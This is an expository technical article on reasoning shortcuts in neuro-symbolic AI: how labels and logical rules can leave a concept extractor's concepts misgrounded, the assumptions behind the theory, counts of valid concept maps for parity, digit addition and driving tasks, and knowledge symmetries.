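# When labels and logical rules determine what a neuro-symbolic model's concepts mean

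## Learning concepts from labels and rules

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbolic reasoning, often in the form of logical rules. A common design is the neuro-symbolic predictor, in which a neural network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into a small number of discrete facts, and a fixed set of rules turns those facts into an answer. People write the rules in advance, but the network must learn to extract the facts, usually from training data that contain only inputs and final answers, because annotating every fact in every input is expensive.

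A *concept* is one of the discrete variables in the rules, such as the value of a digit or whether a pedestrian is present. A *concept vector* gives a value to each concept. The *knowledge*, K, is the set of rules that link concepts to the answer, or *label*, and most of the theory assumes that these rules are correct. The *concept extractor* is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over concept vectors for each input. The *inference layer*, β, is the function that maps a concept vector to the label that follows from K.

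*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced what has become the standard small example. Each pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is labelled only with the sum of its digits, so an image of a 3 beside an image of a 5 is labelled 8. The two concepts are the two digits, and K is the rule that the label equals their sum. An ordinary classifier could learn the task by choosing directly among the 19 possible sums, but it would not produce a digit recogniser that could be used for other tasks. The network inside DeepProbLog can be reused to add numbers of several digits without further training. That reuse depends on the output "3" corresponding to images of a 3, although no training example labels a single digit.

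The other example is a car that must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2026 overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, uses a simplified version of a task built on real driving scenes. The two concepts that matter here are whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian. K requires the car to stop if at least one is present and lets it go otherwise. Each training image is labeled only with the correct action.

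### How the rules enter training

Suppose that the concept extractor gives one dashcam image a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. DeepProbLog, a programming language that adds neural networks to probabilistic logic, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept vectors that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every concept vector c with β(c) = y,

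where x is the input and y the label. If the two concepts are independent, "red light only" has probability 0.72, "pedestrian only" 0.02 and "both" 0.18, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label. Other systems with a probabilistic-logic layer work on the same principle and differ mainly in how they make the sum tractable, since the number of concept vectors can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

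Semantic Loss has the network predict both the concepts and the label, and adds a penalty to the training objective equal to the negative logarithm of the same sum, here −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. Semantic Loss doesn't use the rules after training, so the predicted label can then violate them.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on those degrees, and training raises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy K.

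Abductive learning uses the rules to infer concepts from the label. It takes the extractor's most probable concept vector, searches for the nearest vector that yields the correct label under K, and trains the extractor as if that vector were the true one. Suppose the correct label is "stop" and the extractor's most probable vector represents an empty road. If distance is the number of concepts that must change, "red light only" and "pedestrian only" are equally near, and K provides no basis for choosing between them.

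All four families share this insensitivity. If the two probabilities in the example are swapped, so that a red light has 0.2 and a pedestrian 0.9, DeepProbLog still gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. The label constrains only the total probability of the concept vectors that lead to it, not how that total is divided among them.

### A network that fits every label with the wrong concepts

Suppose a network outputs "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The table compares its outputs with the truth in each of the four possible situations.

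| Red light present | Pedestrian present | Correct action | Network's output for red light | Network's output for pedestrian | Action under K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | no | no | go |
| no | yes | stop | yes | no | stop |
| yes | no | stop | yes | no | stop |
| yes | yes | stop | yes | no | stop |

The last column matches the third in every row, so the network reaches the same training loss as one that recognises both concepts. Gradient descent therefore does not favour the intended solution over this one.

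Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The predictor's labels are accurate and comply with the knowledge, but its concepts do not have their intended meaning. Machine learning already had a broader notion of shortcut, for classifiers that exploit accidental features of the data such as watermarks or background pixels. A reasoning shortcut can arise without such features, since the wrong solution fits even when the car's data is clean and its rule is correct.

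Label accuracy cannot reveal the problem, because the intended predictor and the faulty one give the same label for every training and test image as long as the rule stays the same. The explanation that comes with the label is wrong (the car stops for a pedestrian and the stated reason is a red light), but someone has to compare the concepts with the image to notice. Otherwise, the error appears when a later task reuses the concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) argues that the harm occurs at this stage, and the usual example is an ambulance with permission to cross red lights.

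In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between action and concept scores on the full driving task, which has 21 concepts and four possible actions. They scored models with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. DeepProbLog trained on the actions alone reached 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels to the training data raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2, so choosing between the two models by action score would have favored the one with worse concepts. Perceptual difficulty explains part of the low concept score, since an extractor trained directly on concept labels reached only 60.3. The remaining gap of about 20 points between that extractor and the model trained on actions alone is hard to explain that way. They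 also found that for certain actions the network mapped all the true concept vectors to a single one.

### Why more data of the same kind may not help

In ordinary supervised learning, a larger training set tends to remove wrong solutions, but here that depends on what the new examples contain. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a toy version of digit addition with two training pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network that classifies each image on its own can fit both labels by reading every digit correctly. It can also fit them by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 is 9 and 1 + 4 is 5. A thousand more images of the same two pairs, in different handwriting, would not rule out either reading. A pair of 2s with the label 4 would rule out the wrong one, which would give 4 + 4 = 8.

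No such extra example exists for the car, because the table already covers every combination of red light and pedestrian, and the faulty network passes all of them.

Digit addition can have the same weakness when one network processes both images together. In an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), such a network can output (8, 2) for every pair of digits that adds up to 10. It can also output one fixed pair for each of the other sums. It then gives the correct sum for every possible pair of digits without learning to recognize any of them.

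In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often reasoning shortcuts occur when the training set contains every combination of concepts. One task was digit addition. In the other, the label was the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd), so four different concept vectors share each label. They trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks from different random starting points until they had 30 runs of each that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On parity, every run of every method had a reasoning shortcut. On digit addition, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. Both tasks are small and suited to the purpose, so the rates are little guide to how common shortcuts are in applications. But the results show that a complete, noiseless training set does not by itself prevent shortcuts, and that the problem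 is not limited to one way of using the rules.

### From symbol grounding to reasoning shortcuts

This problem predates neuro-symbolic predictors. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols or the minds of their interpreters. He compared the task to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed a hybrid system in which a neural network learns which sensory features go with each elementary name, and symbolic descriptions build on those names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could then identify a zebra from the description "horse with stripes" without having seen one.

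The concept extractor plays the role that Harnad gave to the neural network, but it learns from less information. In his sketch, the network learns from sensory images and feedback about their names. A neuro-symbolic predictor usually gets feedback only on the label that the rules produce from the names, and several combinations of names can produce the same label.

Early work on neuro-symbolic systems ran into reasoning shortcuts before there was a theory of them. The 2026 overview traces the first observations to the DeepProbLog paper and to work by other groups in 2020 and 2021. In 2023 Marconato and co-authors described reasoning shortcuts in a study of continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks and has to carry its concepts from one to the next. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, from the same year, formally defined a shortcut as a concept distribution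 that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true one. It also gave a way to count shortcuts. Other groups added results on learning from finite data. The overview, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, brought this work together and explicitly connected it with Harnad's problem.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of identifiability. Concepts are *identifiable* when every solution that fits the data perfectly assigns them in the same way. The paper's example is a weaker form of digit addition, with three images and the single requirement that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that outputs 0 for every image meets this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0.

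### The question and the four factors behind it

Some tasks leave a single solution and others leave very many. The theory is meant to explain when the knowledge and the labels leave only the intended concepts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues traced this to four factors.

The knowledge matters first because it determines how many concept vectors share a label. The car's rule maps three of its four concept vectors to "stop", so the label alone cannot distinguish them. If the rule gave each concept vector its own label, no shortcut would be possible.

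The training data help rule out wrong solutions through their *support*, or coverage, which is the set of true concept combinations that occur in the examples. Each combination adds a condition that a wrong solution must meet, as the extra pair of 2s does in the toy example. More images of a combination already in the support add no new conditions.

The training objective determines which solutions count as good. The faulty car fully meets an objective that depends only on labels. If the network also had to reconstruct the image from its concepts and from separate variables for style, it would be penalized for giving the same concept vector to a pedestrian and a red light.

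Architecture limits which solutions a network can express. For example, a network can output (8, 2) for every pair of digit images that adds up to 10 only if it reads both images together. In the 2023 experiments, when the extractor was restricted so that each learned concept depended only on its own true concept, the share of runs with a shortcut fell to zero on both parity and digit addition for all three methods. That result relied on training sets with every combination of concepts. When training used only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, all three methods still learned shortcuts under the same restriction.

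## From trained networks to maps between concept vectors

A concept extractor can have millions of weights, and infinitely many settings of them can produce the same labels, so nobody can list the networks that solve a task. The theory of reasoning shortcuts avoids this by describing a network only by its effect on concept vectors. The car example has four true concept vectors and four possible outputs for each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 functions, few enough for a person or a program to check each one against the rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) took an early step in this direction by formally linking shortcuts to the optima of the training loss. Replacing networks with functions is valid only if the data arise in a particular way.

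### The data process

In the version that Marconato and colleagues set out in 2023, each training example begins with a vector g of true concepts and a style s. For a pair of digit images, g is the two digits and s is the handwriting. The concepts are discrete, and the style is continuous and independent of them. The input x depends on both g and s, but the label y depends only on g, through K, and never violates K. The training data contain only x and y. The network's concepts have the same names and possible values as the true ones, so g and the network's output belong to the same finite set, C.

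The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes the process in the opposite direction, starting with the input. The extractor that a perfect learner would recover, f\*, maps the input to a distribution over true concepts. The true inference layer, β\*, then maps that distribution to one over labels. In both versions, the input carries no information about the label beyond what the true concepts provide.

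### The assumptions and what fails without them

| In plain words | 2023 form | 2026 form |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts account for the label | Part of the process: g determines y, and s has no effect on it | Completeness: p\*(Y \| x) = β\*(f\*(x)) |
| The input determines the true concepts | A1: x = h(g, s), where h is invertible, and smooth in s | Extrapolability: f\*(x) gives probability 1 to a single concept vector |
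| Each concept vector determines one label | A2: y = β\*(g) | Determinism: β\*(c) gives probability 1 to a single label |

Completeness is the weakest of these requirements, and every theoretical study of reasoning shortcuts relies on it. Suppose drivers in the training data also stop for fallen trees, but the car's only two concepts are still "red light" and "pedestrian". For an otherwise empty road with a tree across it, the intended extractor predicts neither concept, so DeepProbLog gives the correct label, "stop", a probability of zero. A network can fit this example only by predicting a red light or a pedestrian that isn't there, so training penalises the intended concepts.

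An occluded object breaks the second assumption. Suppose a parked van hides the pavement in a set of images without red lights, and a pedestrian is standing behind it in 30% of these scenes. If the label follows the real scene, the best possible network gives "stop" a probability of 0.3 on every such image. But K requires "stop" with certainty for the scenes with a pedestrian. Even the best network therefore fails to reproduce the rule when its predictions are grouped by true concept vector, and the intended solution no longer corresponds to a one-to-one reading of the concepts. The 2023 proof bounds this mismatch by H(Y | X) − H(Y | G), the uncertainty about the label given the image minus the uncertainty given the true concepts. The bound is about 0.61 nats in this example, and it would be zero if A1 held.

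Determinism fails when the rules allow more than one label. Suppose the car also had a concept for an amber light, and drivers stop at amber half the time. A network could match that behaviour by giving probability 0.5 to "red light" and 0.5 to "green light" whenever it sees amber. Predicting only red or only green would give the wrong label distribution. A list of functions that send each true concept vector to one output vector would miss this solution. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that without A2 such mixtures may be the only optima.

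According to the 2026 overview, the last two assumptions hold for digit addition, the driving task and many other common datasets. This is easy to accept for digit addition but less certain for real dashcam images, because even an extractor trained directly on concept labels scored poorly on the full driving task. The extractor may have been weak, but it is also possible that some images do not show all the concepts.

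### When a predictor fits the data perfectly

A predictor combines a concept extractor f with an inference layer β. Its average log-likelihood over the true data distribution, the quantity that training tries to raise, splits into two parts:

E[log p(y | x)] = −E[KL(p\*(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x))] − H(Y | X).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. No network can change the last term. The score is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which gives the basic theorem: a predictor is optimal if and only if

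β(f(x)) = β\*(f\*(x))

for every input x in the data, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. The theorem constrains the composition of f and β, and f appears nowhere on its own.

We can prove non-identifiability by constructing a second optimal extractor. If β\* is not injective, it gives the same label for two different concept distributions p and p′. We can then define a new extractor that outputs p′ wherever f\* outputs p and agrees with f\* everywhere else. The labels do not change, so this extractor is also optimal. In the car example, it could report "pedestrian only" for every image that shows only a red light. The distribution p′ need not occur in the data. Even if no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can report both whenever an image shows only one of them.

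This construction relies on an unrestricted extractor, which can change its output for one group of images without changing it for any others. In digit addition, for example, it can read every (4, 5) as (5, 4). A network that applies the same weights to each image separately cannot do this without also reading (4, 4) as (5, 5), which gives the wrong sum.

Injectivity would require at least as many labels as concept vectors, and digit addition has 19 sums for 100 digit pairs.

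### Replacing the network with a concept map

The corollary establishes that other solutions exist but does not describe them. To do that, the theory summarises each extractor by the average of its outputs over all inputs with the same true concepts:

α(g) = E[f(x)], averaged over the inputs x whose true concept vector is g.

The function α is the *concept map*. It is deterministic if it sends each g to a single concept vector with probability 1. Under A1, the intended extractor's concept map is the identity, which sends every concept vector to itself. In the faulty car example from the previous section, the first entry of each vector is the red light and the second is the pedestrian. The car's concept map leaves (no, no) unchanged and sends the other three vectors to (yes, no). This description leaves out brightness, camera angle and the pedestrian's clothes.

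Averaging discards information, so a bad network could in principle score well after averaging. Lemma 1, the main technical result of the 2023 paper, shows that this doesn't happen at the optimum. Its first part compares two scores. The first is the ordinary log-likelihood of each image's label. The second averages the label probabilities over all images with the same g before taking the logarithm. Because the logarithm is concave, the second score is never lower than the first. For example, if a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on half the images of some g and 0.5 on the other half, the first score is −0.40 and the second is ln 0.7 = −0.36. Under A1 and A2, the best value of both scores is zero, and an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if practically all of them equal 1. A network is therefore optimal on images exactly when its averaged version is optimal on concept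 vectors.

The second part of the lemma is a one-to-one correspondence between deterministic concept maps and deterministic extractors that give the same output for all images of a given g. This again follows from averaging, because the average output can put all its probability on one vector only if the individual outputs do too. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the lemma and adds that the extractor may still differ on a set of images with probability zero.

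The correspondence fails for maps that are not deterministic, because networks that behave very differently can have the same map. Suppose that, for images with only a pedestrian, α gives probability 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". One network with this map assigns probability 0.5 to each on every such image. Another assigns probability 1 to "red light only" when the pedestrian wears dark clothes, which is the case in half of these images, and probability 1 to "pedestrian only" otherwise.

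### The formal definition

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept map α that meets three conditions:

1. α is not the identity.
2. Some extractor that the network can learn has α as its concept map.
3. β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every true concept vector g in the support of the training data.

A map that meets the last condition is a *valid map*, and the identity is always one. The *label class* C_y is the set of all concept vectors that K sends to the label y. A deterministic map is valid if it keeps every g that occurs in the data inside its own label class. The faulty car's map is valid because it moves vectors around within the "stop" class and leaves the only "go" vector in place. Bortolotti and colleagues give another example, in which the label records whether the sum of two digits is odd. Replacing each digit with 0 if it is even and 1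 if it is odd turns (7, 4) into (1, 0), whose sum is also odd.

The 2023 paper used "reasoning shortcut" to mean the network's concept distribution. The overview uses it to mean the map between concept vectors, and calls a network that predicts wrong concepts on inputs from the training distribution a *shortcut predictor*. The distinction matters when some combinations of concepts are missing from the training data. Suppose that no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together. A network might predict the right concepts for every training image but output "neither" when both appear, so the car would drive on. This network is not a shortcut predictor, but its concept map is a reasoning shortcut. When the training distribution covers every combination, only shortcut predictors can give rise to reasoning shortcuts.

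The condition β(α(c)) = β(c) has become the usual starting point, and *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses it to define shortcuts in a much more abstract setting. Ordinary search can also find the maps that satisfy it. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for assignments that meet a list of conditions. The next section covers counting the valid maps.

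### Why different architectures share the same deterministic shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic architectures have the same shortcuts among deterministic maps, even though they handle uncertain concepts in different ways. When the extractor gives probability 1 to a single concept vector, every architecture that respects K must infer the same label from it. In the theory's notation, β(c) = β\*(c) for every c in C.

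Given an image that shows only a pedestrian and has the label "stop", the faulty car's network outputs "red light only" with certainty. This vector belongs to the "stop" class.

- DeepProbLog adds up the probability inside the class and gets 1, the highest possible value.
- Semantic Loss computes −ln 1 = 0, so there is no penalty.
- In Logic Tensor Networks the degree of truth of the rule is 1, provided that the fuzzy operators agree with ordinary logic on the values 0 and 1.
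- Abductive learning looks for the nearest concept vector that yields "stop" and finds the network's own output, at distance zero. It then trains the network to repeat it.

The same argument applies to every image, so a deterministic shortcut for one of these methods is a shortcut for all of them.

The argument does not extend to uncertain outputs. If the network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a degree of truth of 0.5 each, the default "or" in Logic Tensor Networks returns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is not optimal. A probabilistic layer that puts 0.5 on "red light only" and 0.5 on "pedestrian only" still gives "stop" a probability of 1. Methods that share the same shortcuts can also fail at different rates. In the 2023 digit-addition experiment, Semantic Loss learned a shortcut less often than the other two methods.

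### What the theory idealises

The theorem's objective is an average over the true data distribution, which amounts to an infinite training set. The negative result therefore also applies to finite datasets, because an extractor that matches every label in the distribution also matches every label in any sample from it. The positive result doesn't carry over as directly. Even if the identity is the only valid map, a network can fit a finite training set and still assign the wrong concepts to new images, and bounding that error requires separate finite-sample results.

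The theory also assumes perfect optimisation. A network with 99% label accuracy is not an optimum, so its concept map need not be valid. Nor does the theory predict which optimum gradient descent will reach, though there is some evidence that the outcome is not random. On the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that trained models tended towards maps that collapse many digits into a few outputs, which they took as a sign of a bias towards simple solutions.

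Finally, the corollary allows the extractor to be any function from inputs to concept distributions. Real networks are more limited, so the full set of maps can include some that no actual network would learn. But if an unrestricted extractor has no shortcuts on a task, neither does a restricted one, provided that it can still express the intended solution.

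## Counting the concept maps that fit the labels

In the car example, only the empty road has the label "go", so a valid map must send its vector to itself. The other three vectors have the label "stop", and a valid map can send each of them to any of the three. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid maps. One is the identity, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts, including the faulty car's.

Marconato and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general theorem in 2023. The theorem holds for any knowledge, training distribution and architecture, as long as the input determines the true concepts and each concept vector determines a single label.

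### The formula part by part

The theorem, their Theorem 2, gives the number of valid maps as

N = Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G)}, summed over every map α in A.

The condition in the braces defines a valid map α: K must assign the correct label to α(g) for every combination g that occurs in the training data. A is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor can express. If the extractor is unrestricted, A contains every function from concept vectors to concept vectors, which gives 256 maps in the car example. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if a map is valid and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the valid maps in A.

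The proof relies mainly on Lemma 1, which lets us score concept maps instead of networks. The highest possible log-likelihood is zero. A deterministic map gives the correct label for g a probability of either 1 or 0, so its log-likelihood is zero only if that probability is 1 for every g in the support, which is the condition in the braces.

The identity map always fits the labels, because β(g) = β(g). It belongs to A whenever the extractor can express the intended solution, so in that case N is at least 1 and the number of deterministic shortcuts is N − 1. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues subtracts the 1 in its formula, so its count for the same task is one lower, and a task has shortcuts when that count is above 0. The overview's text gives the threshold as 1, which matches the 2023 version of the formula.

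Three of the four factors behind shortcuts appear in the formula. The knowledge is β, the training data is supp(G) and the architecture is A. The fourth, the training objective, enters through the lemma. If training rewards something besides correct labels, the condition in the braces becomes stricter.

### A closed form for joint encoders and complete data

Checking the maps in A one by one soon becomes impossible, but it is unnecessary under two further assumptions. The first is complete support, meaning that every concept vector in C occurs in the training data. The second is that the encoder is joint, meaning that a single network predicts all concepts from the whole input and can express any map.

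Under these assumptions, the count reduces to a series of independent choices. Take a concept vector g with label y. The map is valid at g if α(g) lies in the label class C_y, so there are |C_y| options. Because the encoder can express any map, the choice for one vector does not limit the choice for another, and the options multiply. The class C_y contains |C_y| vectors, each with |C_y| options, so it contributes a factor of |C_y| to the power |C_y|. Multiplying over all labels gives

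N = Π |C_y|^|C_y|, over every label y.

For the car, this is 3³ × 1¹ = 27.

The formula requires both assumptions. If some combinations are missing from the data, some vectors are unconstrained. If the same network processes each object separately, its outputs for different vectors are no longer independent. Marconato and colleagues found no compact closed form for that case, although a solver can still compute the count.

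### Three-bit parity

In the parity task, four of the eight concept vectors are even (000, 011, 101 and 110) and four are odd (001, 010, 100 and 111). The count is therefore

4⁴ × 4⁴ = 256 × 256 = 65,536,

which includes 65,535 shortcuts. One of them outputs 000 for every even vector and 111 for every odd one. Another flips the first two bits and leaves the third alone, which never changes the parity.

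The overview works out the two-bit version, where the label is whether the bits differ. Each class has two vectors, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 valid maps, 15 of which are shortcuts. Each extra bit doubles the size of both classes, so four bits give 8¹⁶ valid maps, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and five give 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

### Two-digit addition

Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, two pairs add up to 1, and so on up to 9, which has ten pairs. The class sizes then fall again, from nine pairs for 10 to a single pair for 18. In general, the sum y has y + 1 pairs if y is at most 9, and 19 − y pairs otherwise. Every size from 1 to 9 occurs twice and 10 occurs once, so

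N = (1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

Nearly all of the 10⁷⁸ maps do more than swap the two digits. Some, for example, read 4 and 6 as 8 and 2. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes addition with every sum in the training data as having only shortcuts that come from commutativity, such as reading a 3 and a 1 as a 1 and a 3. This is too narrow for an unrestricted joint encoder. If swapping were the only ambiguity, each of the 90 pairs with two different digits would have two possible readings and the other ten pairs would have one, giving 2⁹⁰ maps, or about 10²⁷.

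### The driving rules for moving and stopping

In the full driving task, called BDD-OIA, nine of the 21 concepts determine whether the car may move forward or must stop. Three are reasons to move (a green light, traffic to follow and a clear road) and six are reasons to stop, among them a red light, a person and a traffic sign. K rules out moving and stopping at the same time, which leaves three possible labels:

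- Neither action. This requires that none of the nine concepts is present, so the class has one vector.
- Move forward. At least one of the three reasons to move is present, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 vectors.
- Stop. Marconato and colleagues enumerated these with their implementation of the rules and found 280 vectors that satisfy the constraints.

The count for this part of the task is 1¹ × 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, or about 10⁶⁹¹.

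Left and right turns have six concepts each. A turn is allowed if at least one of the three concepts in its favour is present and all three against it are absent, so 7 of the 64 vectors allow the turn and 57 do not. Each turn contributes a factor of 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷. The published total for the whole task is the product of these three counts, about 10⁹⁰³.

That total is too low for a joint encoder like the one in the experiments, where a single network predicted all 21 concepts from the same image features. Multiplying the three counts assumes that the concepts the network predicts for one decision do not depend on the true concepts for the others. Without that assumption, the closed form applies to classes defined by all the actions together. The largest class, "stop, no left turn, no right turn", has 280 × 57 × 57 = 909,720 concept vectors, and its factor alone has more than five million digits.

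Complete support is also unrealistic here, because the three groups together permit more than a million concept vectors and the training set has about 16,000 frames. Missing combinations only remove conditions from the formula, so they cannot make the true number of valid maps lower than the formula's count.

### What the class sizes imply

With four concept vectors, as in the car example, there are only five ways to divide them into classes. The table shows how much the count depends on the division.

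| Class sizes | Example of a rule | Valid maps for a joint encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every situation has the same label | 4⁴ = 256 |
| 3 and 1 | Stop for a red light or a pedestrian | 3³ × 1¹ = 27 |
| 2 and 2 | Whether two bits differ | 2² × 2² = 16 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | The sum of two bits | 2² × 1¹ × 1¹ = 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | A separate label for each situation | 1 |

A class with one vector contributes a factor of 1, so it adds no ambiguity. Every valid map sends that vector to itself. This applies to the pairs (0, 0) and (9, 9) in digit addition and to the scene with none of the nine concepts in the driving task.

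Large classes dominate the product. In the driving task, the "stop" class accounts for about 685 of the 691 orders of magnitude, and "move forward" for fewer than six. A rule that makes "move forward" more specific would therefore barely change the count. Splitting the "stop" class in half, for instance by distinguishing braking from waiting, would divide the count by 2²⁸⁰, or about 10⁸⁴, leaving about 10⁶⁰⁷ maps.

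Choosing a better rule with the same number of labels would also not help much. For a fixed number of labels, the product is smallest when the classes are equally large, so any rule that sorts the 100 digit pairs into 19 labels leaves at least (100/19)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷², valid maps. Ordinary addition leaves 10⁷⁸, which is not far above this minimum.

The count is 1 only if every factor is 1. For a joint encoder with complete support, the concept map is therefore identifiable among deterministic maps if and only if every label class has a single concept vector. This is the injective β requirement from the previous section, but the count also measures how far a task is from meeting it. According to the overview, a 2024 statistical analysis by Yang and colleagues arrives at the same threshold. If some label in the data has more than one concept vector, there is an extractor with zero label loss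 and arbitrarily high concept loss.

Theorem 2 counts only deterministic maps. For methods based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of two valid maps is also optimal if the network can express it, so a count of 2 may mean infinitely many solutions. If the count is 1, no mixture is optimal.

### How likely training is to find a shortcut

A larger count would mean a greater risk if training picked one of the valid maps at random, with equal probability. The intended map would then turn up once in 65,536 runs on parity and practically never on addition.

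The 2023 experiments with complete support do not fit this account. Every run on parity learned a shortcut, but a few runs on addition learned the intended concepts, even though addition has about 10⁷⁴ times as many valid maps. The intended concepts appeared far more often than they would by chance.

The networks may explain part of this, though the experiment did not test that explanation. For parity, the network received the true bits as input and had one hidden layer of three units, so every error came from the map rather than from perception. For addition, the network had three convolutional layers followed by a single linear layer. A linear layer adds up evidence from different parts of the image, so maps in which each output depends on one digit may be easier to learn than maps that treat every pair as a separate case. Such a network may be unable to learn some of the 10⁷⁸ maps at all.

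Dividing the count by the number of all possible maps reverses the ranking of the two tasks. On parity, one map in 256 is valid. On addition, the share is roughly one in 10¹²¹, because 100 concept vectors allow 100¹⁰⁰ maps. The ranking by share matches the observed order, but two tasks are too few to show that the share predicts anything.

The count worked better as a test of whether a task has any shortcuts. In the runs with a restricted extractor, where Marconato and colleagues found no shortcuts on either task, the identity was the only valid map. The benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues includes a program, countrss, that determines before training whether a task has shortcuts and how many. Even if a task has shortcuts, a given network may not learn one. The overview also distinguishes shortcuts that can occur from shortcuts that must, and describes their frequency in real applications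 as difficult to gauge.

### How wrong a shortcut is

Of the car's 26 shortcuts, 6 misread the concept vector for one of the four situations, 12 for two and 8 for three. A misread vector can still be partly correct. When a red light and a pedestrian are both present, the faulty car reports only the red light, so one of its two concepts is correct.

The closed form gives the average number of vectors misread by a valid map chosen at random. In a class of M vectors, such a map reads each vector correctly with probability 1/M, so on average it reads one vector per class correctly, whatever the class size. It therefore misreads an average of 6 of the 8 vectors on parity, 81 of the 100 pairs on addition, and 285 of the 288 vectors in the moving-and-stopping part of the driving task. These averages depend only on the number of concept vectors and the number of labels, and they may not describe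 trained models because training does not choose a map at random.

A small experiment from 2023 shows that the count can be a very poor measure of damage. The training data contained only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. One network read each digit separately, and the label was either the sum or the product of the two digits.

For the sum, the valid maps are the identity and one that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, which gives the correct sums 1, 2 and 4. For the product, the pair 1 and 3 has the label 3, so the network can read these digits correctly or swap them. It must read 0 as 0. It can read 2 as anything, because the only training pair with a 2 also has a 0. Marconato and colleagues counted eight valid maps for the product, allowing four possible readings of the 2. The second map for the sum uses the value 4, which is not among those four. Allowing all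 ten digits for both tasks gives 20 valid maps for the product.

The product has more shortcuts by either count, but the networks trained on it learned better concepts.

| Method | Sum: label F1 | Sum: concept F1 | Product: label F1 | Product: concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 67.4 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 78.1 |

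The sum's only shortcut misreads all four digits, which explains the concept score of zero. Semantic Loss shows this most clearly because it fitted the labels almost perfectly. The other two methods had much lower label scores on the sum, so they had not reached an optimum and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. On the product, many shortcuts misread only the 2. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read that digit correctly, which is consistent with a concept score of a little over 75 across the four digits.

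The count also gives every concept vector the same weight. A map that misreads only a rare situation adds as much to N as one that misreads the most common scene on the road. An error measure must account for both how often each vector occurs and how far the valid maps disagree about it. According to the overview, He and Li showed in 2025 that, as the training set grows, the disagreement among the solutions that satisfy the constraints controls the concept error.

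## Symmetries of the knowledge

Only some of the damage that the car's 27 valid maps do to the concepts can be undone. One map exchanges "red light only" with "pedestrian only" and leaves the other two vectors unchanged. Anyone who knew about the exchange could undo it by renaming the network's outputs. The faulty car's map sends all three "stop" vectors to "red light only", so no renaming can recover which of the three situations was on the road.

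A *symmetry* of the knowledge is an invertible function σ from C to C that preserves every label, so β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every concept vector c. The exchange is a symmetry, but the faulty car's map is not, because it sends three vectors to one and so cannot be inverted.

### The symmetry group

A symmetry must keep every vector inside its own label class. Since it never sends two vectors to the same place, it can only rearrange the members of each class. Conversely, any rearrangement within the classes is a symmetry. A class of n vectors has n! rearrangements, and these multiply across classes as the valid maps do, so the number of symmetries is

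Π |C_y|!, over every label y.

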